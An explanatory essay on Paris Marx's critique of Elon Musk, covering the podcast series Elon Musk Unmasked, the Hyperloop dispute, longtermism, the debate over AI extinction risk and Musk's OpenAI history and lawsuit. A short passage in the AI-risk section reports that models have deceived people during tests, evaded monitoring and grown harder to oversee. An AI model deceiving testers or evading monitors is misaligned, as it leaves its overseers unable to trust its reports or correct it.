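# Paris Marx's critique of Elon Musk and his warnings about AI

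## Paris Marx and the series Elon Musk Unmasked

Paris Marx is a Canadian technology critic who hosts *Tech Won't Save Us*, a weekly podcast about the tech industry and the people who run it. Marx also writes the newsletter *Disconnect* and has published two books, *Road to Nowhere* (2022), on what Silicon Valley gets wrong about transport, and *Hyperscale* (2026). Marx has covered Elon Musk since the mid-2010s, and Musk's transport schemes take up a good part of *Road to Nowhere*. In October and November 2023, Marx brought this work together in *Elon Musk Unmasked*, a four-part audio series billed as a portrait of Musk "without the layer of boosterism that usually surrounds him". The series is openly advocacy, and Marx tells listeners at the outset that boosting Musk was a terrible mistake.

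Musk grew up in South Africa and made his first fortune in the internet boom of the 1990s. Jacobin's *Taking a Good, Long Look Into Elon Musk and "Muskism"* (2026) lists his businesses as the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX, the social network X (formerly Twitter), the AI company xAI with its chatbot Grok, the brain-implant maker Neuralink and the tunnelling firm Boring Company. Only Tesla and SpaceX were profitable, with about $12 billion between them. xAI has since become part of SpaceX. The Carnegie Endowment, introducing a 2026 discussion of Musk, also credits him with helping to put Donald Trump back in office.

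Much of the argument about Musk concerns a few ideas that he did not invent. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future prospects. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, told FoC Media (2023) that the Oxford professor Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in an article around 2002, and that longtermism developed around it. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and in its strong forms the overriding one. Part of the reasoning is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Deccan Herald's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania* explains that preparing for an asteroid strike or a nuclear war that would end the species can therefore take priority over relieving the poverty of a few hundred million people today. A settlement on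 Mars fits this reasoning because it might survive a catastrophe on Earth, and Musk calls it life insurance.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Such a system could be an existential risk even without being hostile, because its makers might be unable to control it. Musk has voiced this worry for years.

Torres belonged to the longtermist movement before turning against it, so they have inside knowledge but are not a neutral critic. Menhard's German interview with Torres, *An odd and peculiar ideology*, introduces longtermism as the central school of thought of tech magnates such as Musk. Before the series, Marx had Torres on the podcast for *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite*, an episode about longtermism as a way for billionaires to justify ignoring present crises while they accumulate wealth and pursue space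 colonies. Marx had therefore covered the philosophical part of the case against Musk before starting on the biography.

### The four episodes

Marx opens *Elon Musk Unmasked* with Musk's changing story about an emerald mine. In 2014 Musk told Forbes that his father had a share in a mine in Zambia, and described a flight he made at 15 in a plane full of contraband. The interview disappeared from the web within two months, but the Internet Archive had saved it, and the journalist has confirmed that it took place. In April 2023 Musk told the BBC that the mine had never existed, a denial his mother backs but his father does not. Marx is interested in how Musk told the story while it suited him and then fought it, and does not claim to know how much of the original was true. Musk's account of the money behind Zip2, his first company, also changed. A biographer, Ashlee Vance, reported that Musk's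 father gave his sons $28,000 to get it going. Musk denied in 2017 receiving any money from his father, then tweeted in 2019 that his father had supplied 10% of a $200,000 funding round.

In Part 1, "Origins of an Oligarch," Marx's main claim is that Musk revises his past, and that the revisions hide where his politics and his sense of mission come from. Marx's guests were Linette Lopez of Insider, John Eligon of the New York Times, the Canadian documentary producer Ira Basen and the science fiction author Annalee Newitz. Eligon and a colleague had interviewed 13 people who knew Musk in South Africa. He described a wealthy white suburb where Black people appeared mostly as servants, and a school where, according to one classmate, teachers framed the struggle against apartheid as terrorism. Marx adds that Musk has said he left the country at 17 partly to avoid serving in its army, but Marx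 still thinks it "probably fair" to say that some apartheid-era ideas stuck with him.

Basen's subject was Musk's maternal grandfather, Joshua Haldeman. Haldeman supported a movement to replace democracy with rule by experts, later backed a right-wing populist party, and then moved his family from Canada to South Africa. Marx takes the evidence of Haldeman's antisemitism from Joshua Benton's reporting in The Atlantic. The antisemitism is well documented, but Haldeman's influence on Musk is not. Haldeman died when Musk was a toddler, and Marx concedes that it is hard to know how much Musk learned of his politics.

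The pages on science fiction are better supported, because Marx can rely on Musk's own words. Musk says he had an existential crisis as a teenager, got no help from religious texts or from Schopenhauer and Nietzsche, and found his answer in Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. He concluded from it that humanity does not yet know which questions to ask about the universe, and that spreading consciousness to other planets and stars would improve its chances of finding out. He has also named Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels as fundamental to the creation of SpaceX. In those books, a mathematician foresees the fall of a galactic empire and works to shorten the dark age that will follow. Marx thinks Musk sees himself in that role, and that it lets him put Mars ahead of problems people have now. Newitz objects that Adams distrusted billionaires and would have made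 fun of Musk. Newitz may well be right about Adams, but Musk could have misread the novel and still sincerely believe what he took from it.

Part 2, "Creating the Genius Myth", is about publicity. Marx argues that "Elon Musk" is partly a character that Musk began to build in the late 1990s and the press then enlarged. In 1999 he had a CNN crew on hand for the delivery of his million-dollar McLaren. The next year, colleagues at X.com, the online bank that became PayPal, had the board remove him as chief executive while he was on his honeymoon. In 2001 he told CNN he had decided to move on because running a large company did not suit him. By 2008 he was saying he had conceded to the board when he could have fought.

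Marx interviewed Newitz, Lopez, Lora Kolodny of CNBC, the freelance reporter Karl Bode and Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote *Ludicrous*, a critical history of Tesla. Niedermeyer gives the most useful account of how the myth spread. Small websites about Tesla depended on traffic, and a single retweet from Musk could give a site a good month, so the sites competed for his retweets by praising him more and attacking his critics harder. Niedermeyer doubts that anyone planned this. Kolodny adds that the Bloomberg Terminal, a data service that traders rely on, lists these fan sites alongside ordinary news outlets, so their enthusiasm reaches investors. Marx and Bode attribute the rest to a tech press that wanted to believe the myth, had little money for investigation and feared losing access to Musk.

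The people in this episode do not quite agree on Musk's motives. Lopez calls his behaviour simple self-aggrandizement and borrows a line from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Musk wants the world saved only if he can be the one to save it. Marx says Musk may have started by playing a character, but now "clearly believes himself to be the genius innovator". This matters for the question of AI because, if Marx is right, Musk is not lying when he repeats his own publicity.

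In Part 3, "Building An Empire", Marx compares the stories with what happened at the companies. The guests are Lopez, Kolodny, Niedermeyer, the transport journalist Alissa Walker and the climate journalist Amy Westervelt. Marx begins with Tesla, which Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning founded in 2003. They had already come up with the battery pack and the plan to start with a sports car and work down to cheaper models when Musk invested in April 2004. Musk's design demands then helped raise the production cost of the first car to $140,000, against a target of $50,000. He forced Eberhard out as chief executive in 2007, and a 2009 legal settlement allowed Musk to call himself a cofounder.

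The series next covers public money, above all a $465 million loan from the US Department of Energy. In February 2009 Musk told customers by email that the department expected to pay out within four to five months. Niedermeyer found that the department had rejected the application in December and that Tesla did not reapply until May. Tesla also earned billions of dollars by selling emissions credits to other carmakers. According to Niedermeyer, the company raised its share of credits by demonstrating a battery-swapping system that it never seriously put into use.

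The longest run of evidence in the episode concerns self-driving cars. Marx plays Musk's forecasts in order: full autonomy in about three years (September 2015), a drive from Los Angeles to New York with no hand on the wheel by the end of 2017, and more than a million robotaxis on the road by 2020. None of these came true on time, and Tesla had no robotaxis when the episode came out, though it opened a small service in Austin, Texas, in 2025. Marx also treats the Boring Company's tunnels and the Hyperloop, a proposed vacuum-tube train, as promises that drew attention from public transport and came to little. He cites Vance's 2015 biography for the claim that Musk floated the Hyperloop in the hope of killing California's high-speed rail project. Vance later called this reading "vaguely accurate but a disingenuous take", although the passage Marx quotes does report that Musk said as much.

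Marx is less careful about the case of Martin Tripp, a Tesla worker who leaked figures on factory waste to Lopez in 2018. After firing Tripp, Tesla told the police that he was on his way to shoot up the factory, which was false. Tesla said it had received an anonymous call. Marx says that nobody knows who made the call, but a few sentences later describes the affair as an attempt to get a former employee swatted, meaning to have armed police sent after him on a false report. The evidence in the episode shows that Tesla pursued Tripp and promoted the story to reporters even after the sheriff had dismissed it, but not who invented the threat.

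Part 4, "Shaping the Future", deals with Musk's ideas about humanity's future. It came out on 2 November 2023 and runs for a little over an hour. Its main claim, according to Marx's episode notes, is that Musk built a myth of his own genius and now uses it to spread harmful ideologies, which justify his hoarding wealth for projects he thinks should be central to humanity's future. The series page lists other questions Marx set out to answer, including what drives Musk, where his ideas come from, whether they would bring the wide benefits he claims, and whether anyone should try to realise them.

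Marx interviewed seven people for this part, more than for any other. Four were new to the series: Torres; Mary-Jane Rubenstein, who wrote *Astrotopia*; Julia Black, a reporter at The Information; and Eric Roesch, an expert in environmental compliance. Newitz, Eligon and Lopez returned. Roesch had already been on the podcast to discuss *SpaceX's Regulatory Evasion Has Consequences*, about the damage from the launch of SpaceX's Starship rocket in April 2023. The books cited are the two Musk biographies, by Vance and Walter Isaacson, and Eric Berger's *Liftoff*, on the early years of SpaceX. The guests are mostly critics, and none of them defends longtermism or comes from Musk's companies.

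### How much the series has to do with AI

The series contains very little direct discussion of AI as a danger, and Parts 1 and 2 contain none. The closest Part 1 comes is the tweet about *Foundation*, in which Musk also mentions the "Zeroth Law", Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not harm humanity or let it come to harm. Marx reads the tweet as a clue to SpaceX and does not discuss the robot rule. The notes to Part 4 do not mention AI either, although Torres's field includes it.

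The one direct remark about Musk's fear of AI comes from Niedermeyer in Part 3, when he explains why he thinks Musk was wrong to rely on cameras alone for self-driving. Musk reasons that people drive with two eyes, so a computer should need only cameras. In Niedermeyer's view, this overlooks most of what the brain does when a person drives. He ties the mistake to Musk's belief that AI is about to enslave everyone, and concludes that Musk "fundamentally thinks AI is way, way smarter than it is". He said this in 2023, and AI has improved enormously since. The remark is odd in a series about a man who invents things to suit himself, because Niedermeyer treats the fear as sincere but mistaken. Marx neither endorses nor disputes the point, and returns to the chronology of Tesla's promises.

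Timing explains some of the silence about Musk's AI ventures. Musk had founded xAI earlier in 2023, but the company did not release Grok until the day after Part 4 came out, and he did not sue OpenAI until the following year. Marx has continued to cover Musk. In May 2025 the podcast carried *The Roots of Elon Musk's War on Empathy*, an interview with the journalist Julia Carrie Wong that again covered longtermism. A year later, in *Muskism is the New Fordism*, Marx interviewed Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff, whose book *Muskism* treats Musk's career as the model of a new economic system.

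## Marx's argument that Musk's futurism serves his businesses

Marx had set out the main argument of the series a year earlier, in the August 2022 TIME essay *Elon Musk Is Convinced He's the Future*. In the essay, which came out of the research for *Road to Nowhere*, Marx criticizes Musk's visions of electric cars, tunnels and Mars but does not discuss AI as a danger. Marx thinks these visions serve Musk's companies better than they serve the public, and that people who admire Musk for them have made him richer and harder to hold to account.

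### The argument of the TIME essay

Marx writes that supporters and news outlets spent two decades praising the stories Musk told about Tesla and SpaceX, which let him escape scrutiny while he became the richest man in the world. Musk appealed to people partly because they wanted to believe that technology and the market could change the world without the government. He seemed to prove it, although his companies had relied on billions of dollars in subsidies.

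Marx's essay does not explain how praise turns into investment, but elsewhere in the series Niedermeyer and Kolodny describe how the enthusiasm of Tesla fan sites reaches investors. Marx says more about media attention. In a discussion of the essay with Texas Standard, Marx recalled that Musk had recently joked about buying the football club Manchester United and immediately made headlines. In a 2025 interview with Bao-My Nguyen, *The false narrative of a good Silicon Valley*, Marx added that for years reporters covered the rockets and electric cars but showed little interest in how Musk treated his workers.

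Much of the TIME essay lists what this attention missed. Black workers at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, called it "the plantation" because of the racist abuse there, and women described sexual harassment. Drivers using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had hit highway medians and emergency vehicles, and Marx accuses Musk of continually misleading the public about how safe it was. In 2020 Tesla agreed to buy cobalt from the mining company Glencore, a year after families had sued Tesla over children who died mining cobalt at Glencore's sites in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A court dismissed the suit in 2021, but the campaign group Global Witness reported the next spring that Tesla might still be getting minerals from mines that used child workers. Musk's plan to reach Mars was also harming a town and a nearby wildlife reserve in south Texas.

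These charges are serious, but they do not show that Musk's grand visions concealed anything. Marx's evidence comes from lawsuits, news reports and a campaign group's investigation, so the facts were already public. It is more plausible that people who believed Musk was saving the world were more willing to forgive what they read about his factories. Marx ends the essay close to this weaker claim, writing that the fantasies got people "to accept his growing belligerence".

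Marx also argues that Musk's visions displace better ones. Putting batteries or computers into cars keeps people dependent on cars, when governments could be building transit, cycling routes and railways. In *How Tech Billionaires Are Threatening America's Transportation Future* (2022), an interview with Kea Wilson, Marx partly attributes this to "elite projection", a term from the transit consultant Jarrett Walker. Rich people notice their own problems, such as sitting in traffic, and assume that what works for them will work for everyone. In the TIME essay, Marx goes further, writing that Musk and others in Silicon Valley designed their futures "to meet business needs".

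Musk hates traffic and once suggested that public transport is a place to meet serial killers, so he might have proposed tunnels for cars even if he had no cars to sell. The effect on Tesla's sales would be the same whether his motive was personal or commercial, so the sales aren't evidence of which motive he had.

The Texas Standard interviewer objected that electric cars were rare before Tesla and that SpaceX had transformed satellite launches. Marx conceded that Tesla, with public money, had helped to popularise electric cars after GM, Toyota and others had tried them and pulled back. On SpaceX, Marx changed the question to what a space programme is for, and suggested that the James Webb telescope does more for science than sending people to Mars. The concession about Tesla means that one of Musk's visions can serve his business and also achieve some of what he promised. To show that the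 public lost out overall, Marx needs a case in which Musk's promise hindered something better.

### The Hyperloop and California's railway

Marx's main example is the Hyperloop, which Musk began talking about in 2012. The design he published in August 2013 would send capsules between Los Angeles and San Francisco at up to 700 miles an hour, through a tube with most of the air pumped out. California was then planning a high-speed railway between the same cities. Musk estimated that his system could cost as little as $6 billion. In *The Hyperloop was always a scam*, a 2023 article in Disconnect, Marx cites estimates of at least $100 billion for a system that would carry far fewer people than the train.

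Musk openly disliked the railway. Fortune's *Is Elon Musk's Hyperloop Fatally Flawed* (2015) notes that he attacked it in the first substantive paragraphs of the Hyperloop design paper. The dispute is about how far this dislike explains why he proposed the Hyperloop. In the TIME essay, Marx writes that Musk admitted to his biographer Ashlee Vance that he had no plans to build the Hyperloop and that it "was all about" getting legislators to cancel the railway.

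Jalopnik's *Did Musk Propose Hyperloop to Stop California High-Speed Rail?* reprints the passage from Vance's biography. Vance wrote that Musk seemed to have put out the proposal "just to make the public and legislators rethink the high-speed train", and did not intend to build it. He also gave a more generous motive, that Musk wanted to show people there were more creative ideas that might solve problems and move the state forward. Vance then wrote that with any luck the railway would be cancelled, and that Musk "said as much" in emails and phone calls. In the one email Vance quotes, which is milder, Musk says he might fund or advise on a Hyperloop later, but cannot take his attention off SpaceX and Tesla.

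Most of what Marx says is therefore in the book. Musk hoped the railway would be cancelled, and he was not planning to build the alternative himself. But "all about" is too strong, and Marx is inferring that Musk wanted to protect Tesla's sales, which the passage does not suggest. Disconnect's quotation replaces the sentence about creative ideas with an ellipsis, so readers don't see the one motive Vance offers besides stopping the train. It does include a line that Jalopnik leaves out, in which Vance reports Musk saying that the idea came from his hatred of the rail plan, and that line strengthens Marx's argument a good deal.

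Vance disputed Marx's reading when Jalopnik called him in 2022. He said Musk was reacting to an underwhelming rail proposal, that the Hyperloop was a thought experiment, and that Musk would support a better public transport system if someone offered one. He did not believe Musk was trying to keep people in their cars. He also said Musk never really sold the idea after announcing it, which is hard to reconcile with the Hyperloop design competition that SpaceX hosted and Musk attended in 2017. Jalopnik's article includes no comment from Musk.

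Marx replies in Disconnect that Vance was contradicting his own book, and that the book is more credible because Musk has repeatedly obstructed public transport. The Boring Company, for example, sold cities tunnels that it rarely built and that often displaced realistic transit plans. The contradiction is smaller than Marx makes it, because Musk could have wanted California to cancel this particular railway without objecting to railways in general. Marx later supplied some evidence for that in *Elon Musk is sending DOGE after high speed rail*, a Disconnect article from the end of 2024, which mentions that Musk had praised fast trains in a conversation with Trump. The article is about Musk's Department of Government Efficiency attacking the California project more than a decade after he first did, so his hostility to this line has at least been consistent. Ivo Vegter, in *How Elon Musk's Hyperloop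 sucked up billions and delivered nothing* (2026), links that hostility to a wider libertarian campaign against a late and expensive public project, a third possible motive that has little to do with selling cars.

Marx gave the most accurate version of the claim to Wilson about a month after the TIME essay, saying that fighting the railway was "one of the reasons" for the Hyperloop and that Musk's intentions are open to debate.

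It is unclear whether the Hyperloop harmed California's railway project. The mathematician and transit blogger Alon Levy told Fortune that it was reducing support for the railway among technology enthusiasts in Silicon Valley, but this was an unmeasured impression. Marx himself also blames poor management, overreliance on consultants, trouble buying land and a lack of money. Political opposition, which Musk added to, made several of these problems worse. Nobody has shown that California would have a working line today if he had said nothing.

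### Longtermism as a justification

In the TIME essay, Marx traces Musk's ideas partly to a "technocratic longtermism" that Musk took from Asimov. The last episode of *Data Vampires*, a four-part 2024 podcast series about the data centres behind the AI boom, has a fuller account of longtermism, with Torres again as a guest. There, Marx asks how someone could see the suffering around him, have the money to relieve it, and feel justified in spending it on rockets and AI.

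Torres explains longtermist reasoning as a kind of economics. Longtermists draw heavily on utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce as much good as possible. If each happy life adds some good, a future with more happy lives is better, and the way to get the most is to spread through space. The number would rise further if future people were digital minds living in simulations, because biological people need room and a habitable planet, and far more digital minds would fit into the same space.

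This can outweigh present needs. Suppose the future could hold ten thousand trillion people. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. A project with even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would count for more than almost anything a government could do about hunger.

Marx argues that longtermism gives billionaires a "supposedly moral justification" for keeping enormous fortunes and putting them into AGI and space travel while other people go hungry or have no home. Marx finds the longtermist view of climate change the most perverse example. Many longtermists do not count climate change as an existential risk because they expect some people would survive even severe warming and rebuild.

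A longtermist can partly answer this by saying that Musk is misusing longtermism if he uses it as an excuse. Longtermism does not entitle a billionaire to keep his money or to pick the project he enjoys. Musk would have to show that a rocket company reduces the risk of extinction by more than the same money spent on, for instance, preventing pandemics. If he could not, he would be acting wrongly by longtermist standards. Someone who holds the weaker form of longtermism, in which the far future is one key priority among several, also still has duties to people who are hungry now.

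I find this a good defence of the weaker form, but it does less for the strong one.

 The arithmetic there really does leave little room for present suffering, whoever is spending the money, and Torres's objection to it stands.

It is less clear how much longtermism has influenced Musk. He praised Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and, according to the notes for an earlier episode of Tech Won't Save Us, retweeted praise for one of Bostrom's papers. But Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, at about the time Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk and years before longtermism was a movement, so it can hardly have given him the idea of settling Mars. More likely it offered a respectable argument for something he already wanted to do, which fits Marx's word "justification". Musk may well believe the argument, since people often believe arguments that suit them. Marx allows for this in *Data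 Vampires*, which attributes the tech industry's push for AI to both commercial motives and a "troubling worldview".

### Whether the danger from AI is real

Marx dismisses the idea that AI might escape human control. In an issue of Disconnect from late 2023, Marx wrote that the AI scenario people should fear was visible in recent deployments affecting workers and citizens, "not this bullshit about human-like computers enslaving us". *Data Vampires* gives a longer list of the harms Marx considers real: governments use AI to deny people social support, immigration systems discriminate with it, and armies use it to choose targets. Marx also includes the harm done by data centres. The publisher's description of *Hyperscale* contrasts the "specter of AI overlords" with an environmental disaster that has already begun.

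Marx's criticism has not softened since. In Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale*, an October 2026 interview about the book, Marx said that tech companies want the public to believe their models could decide within ten years to wipe out humanity. Marx called this "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and a very effective distraction from the harm that AI products are doing. This criticism is aimed at the industry in general, and the main example in *Data Vampires* is also Sam Altman rather than Musk. The journalist Julia Black says there that utopian and dystopian predictions about AI are equally fantastical, and that both are useful to someone asking for enormous amounts of money.

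Even if Black is right and Musk benefits from his warnings about AI in the same way, the danger could still be real. Musk has made a fortune from concern about climate change by selling electric cars and emissions credits, and Marx has spent years criticising how he does it. Marx still thinks climate change is a crisis, because the evidence for it does not come from Musk. The danger from AI should be judged in the same way, and Musk's interest in the matter is a good reason to give his word less weight and look at what other people have found.

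Some of those people have little to gain. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* accepts that Altman has behaved like someone who exaggerated the risk while it brought in money and played it down later, but doubts that this is true of most people who are worried. Another comment under the post points to the standing of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two worried researchers who are among the most-cited scientists alive. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Nick Lichtenberg reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (2026) that Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". These resignations don't prove that the warnings are right, but they are hard to explain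 as attempts to promote a former employer's products.

The state of AI in 2026 also counts against Marx. AI agents now finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. When Marx called AGI a science-fiction dream in 2024, the claim was easier to defend than it is in October 2026. Worryingly, models have also deceived people during tests and evaded monitoring, and researchers report that newer models are becoming harder to oversee.

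None of this shows that AI will, or probably will, wipe out humanity within ten years. Companies still direct these systems for most purposes, and a model that misbehaves in a test is far from one that could defeat every attempt to stop it. But the worry depends on very capable systems that their makers cannot reliably control, not on a computer that wants to enslave people. There is now evidence for both the capability and the lack of control, so "delusion" is the wrong word for this risk, even though its size is uncertain.

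In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as firmly as Marx does, but he does not share Marx's view of the people who fear it. He thinks the people at Anthropic mean what they say, and he wants outside intervention because he considers them too eccentric to act reasonably.

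The complaint about distraction could be true even if the danger is real. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, looks for evidence of distraction in new policies, search traffic, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates and the funding of groups that work on present harms. It also draws a comparison with environmentalism. The author finds some reason to think that attention to existential risk has not taken attention or money from present harms so far, but considers none of the evidence conclusive. The forum's members often worry about existential risk, so the post is not a neutral source. Its author thinks the argument over distraction is unimportant and that both sides would do better to discuss how likely and how large the various harms are.

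Some critics of the industry combine the two concerns. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects that AGI and superintelligence get too much attention when existing models already need governing. Marx could take the same position without conceding much. Someone who loses benefits because of a faulty algorithm has a complaint whether or not a later system escapes control, and stricter oversight of the companies would help with both problems.

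## Musk's case that he is guarding against dangerous AI

Musk began warning about AI years before he had his own AI company. In October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat people face, and that by developing it they were "summoning the demon". He was referring to stories in which a man is sure he can control a demon with a pentagram and holy water, but fails. Musk also said he was coming round to the idea of government oversight. Three months later he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, for research on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Tesla had just announced Autopilot, and his warnings did not obviously help to sell it.

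Around this time Musk fell out with his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Musk said he used to stay at Page's house and talk to him late into the night about AI safety. He felt that Page did not take it seriously enough and wanted to build a "digital god" as soon as possible. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a 2015 conversation that Musk later recounted in court. By Musk's account, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and when Musk raised the risks, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. The journalist Garrison Lovely cites several other, independent reports that Page has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction in much the same terms.

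Musk says OpenAI exists because of that insult. He wanted it to be the opposite of Google, a non-profit that gave its technology away, because he thought the profit motive could make AI dangerous. He and Altman spent weeks discussing their fear that Google would control AI, and they founded OpenAI with nine others in December 2015. Musk donated at least $38 million to it.

The reasoning behind OpenAI was roughly that a machine smarter than people could escape their control, and that a company that has to earn a return would be tempted to build one in a hurry. Someone who took the danger seriously should therefore build it first, in an organisation without shareholders. Another well-funded laboratory speeds up the race, and OpenAI sped it up a great deal, but Musk may have sincerely believed in the plan even if it was mistaken. His donations did not buy him shares, and Mike Isaac, who covered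 the trial for the New York Times, said in Amanpour and Company's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) that Musk did not really expect a return on them. Hardly anyone outside the field cared about AI in 2015, so if Musk's fear was a sales pitch from the beginning, it is hard to say what he was selling.

In late 2024, Lovely also argued against the wider suspicion that technology companies invented the danger of extinction to advertise their products or put off regulation. In Lovely's view, if the story helped the biggest companies, their heads should be telling it, but most of them play down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than any other company, compared the technology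 to a microwave oven. Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm Lovely found who had said outright that AI is an existential risk. In 2014, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings.

Lovely adds that the founders of AI companies have become more cheerful as their companies have grown. In 2015 Altman said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but his 2024 essay about the future of AI did not mention extinction. Lovely puts the change down to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators. If warnings of extinction were good advertising, Altman would have had good reason to keep making them.

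This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Big Tech made up the danger. It works less well against Marx and Julia Black, who are talking about founders who need to raise enormous sums. A new company may benefit from a frightening story even if the same story would embarrass an established one. Musk doesn't fit Lovely's pattern either, since he kept warning people after he had his own AI company and investors. That could be because he means it, or because his rivals were ahead of him and had more to lose from public alarm.

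### Musk's departure from OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised that advanced AI would cost far more than a non-profit could raise. According to Isaac, they had expected to need millions or tens of millions of dollars and now thought it might take billions. They discussed setting up a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to run it and own a majority. That September Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, objected in an email to Musk that later became public. They wrote that he had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but that the negotiations had shown them that absolute control was extremely important to him. Musk replied that they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying.

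Early in 2018 Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board in February. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would avoid a conflict of interest, because Tesla was recruiting AI researchers for its self-driving cars. That may well have been true, but it left out the struggle over who would be in charge. Musk has since said he also had disagreements with the organisation (Fortune, 2024).

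The Tesla proposal is awkward for Musk because Tesla has shareholders who expect a return, which is what he had objected to at Google. He could say, perhaps rightly, that OpenAI needed Tesla's money to keep up with Google. But that would mean he cared less about OpenAI being a non-profit than about who ran it. Still, someone who really believed AGI could kill everyone, and trusted only himself to build it, might have made the same proposal.

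### The pause letter and xAI

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,000 other people had signed, including prominent AI researchers. The signatories complained of an "out-of-control race" and wanted the laboratories to use the pause to work out shared safety rules with independent experts. The letter appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Musk had funded in 2015.

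Musk had been saying similar things in private. In February he had texted Altman that "the fate of civilization is at stake" (Roytburg, 2026, *Musk vs. Altman*). He had no public audience to impress, although he may have wanted to pressure Altman.

But on 9 March 2023, nearly three weeks before the letter made the news, Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada. He was asking other companies to stop while he set up his own to do the same work. A pause would have hardly slowed xAI, which had no model, let alone one stronger than GPT-4, and could have spent the six months hiring researchers and buying chips.

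That June, at a technology conference in France, Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had only wanted to put his view on record. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, points out that many signatories had taken the letter seriously. The remark sounds cynical, but it makes the worst interpretation of the letter less likely. If Musk expected nobody to stop, he can't have been relying on a pause to let xAI catch up. Expecting to fail doesn't make a person insincere, either. Hinton, who shares Musk's worry, thought the pause made no sense because the research would happen in China instead.

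When Musk presented xAI to the public in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but he didn't think this was realistic, so he thought it better to build an AI that would turn out well. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. I think his support for the bill is better evidence of sincerity than the letter, because the bill would have applied to xAI too. Companies that are behind have less to lose from rules that slow everyone down, but most of them still opposed the bill or kept quiet.

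Musk's forecasts have remained dramatic. In a 2026 interview with The Economist, transcribed by Cockatoo, he guessed that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. In April 2026 he told a court that it could kill everyone. Ars Technica's *Musk and Altman face off in trial that will determine OpenAI's future* (2026) suggested before the trial that his "shifting stance on AI dangers" might complicate the case. The shift is clearer in what he does about the danger than in how he describes it. In 2015 he funded a non-profit, and by 2026 he was warning the public about AI while building it for profit. He has never been purely a pessimist. At the conference in France he said that the most likely outcome was good, and that if there were an AI apocalypse he would still want to be alive to see it.

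### The lawsuit and the trial

Marx does not seem to have commented on the lawsuit, the trial or Musk's part in founding OpenAI, so the evidence below bears on Marx's argument but is not part of it.

Musk first sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court on 29 February 2024. *When the worst person you know makes a good point* (Ingram) explains that he accused them of breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices because OpenAI had created a for-profit business and restricted access to its technology. He wanted OpenAI to open up the technology and the defendants to pay back his money. *OpenAI pushes back on Musk after lawsuit* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) quotes OpenAI's reply that he had sued "when we started making meaningful progress" without him. The law professor Anupam Chander suggested to Fortune that Musk was trying to establish his place in the history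 of generative AI.

Musk withdrew the suit after a few months and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. He now accused Altman and Brockman of fraud and racketeering, claiming that they had knowingly misled him from the start. In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) countersued, accusing him of trying to slow the company down for his own benefit. The same month, twelve former OpenAI employees told the court that the company had abandoned its non-profit roots. This gave Musk's complaint some support from people who, unlike him, had no rival company to promote. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers threw out part of the case in May 2025 but let the claims of fraud and unjust enrichment go ahead.

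A few weeks before the trial, Musk changed his demands, asking that any damages go to OpenAI's non-profit arm and that Altman lose his seat on its board. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of 'Ambush' as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026), OpenAI called this a "legal ambush" and said he was trying to recast his public narrative. Giving up the damages made it harder to say Musk was suing for the money. But Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit* observed that a victory would still have hugely benefited xAI, since he also wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company.

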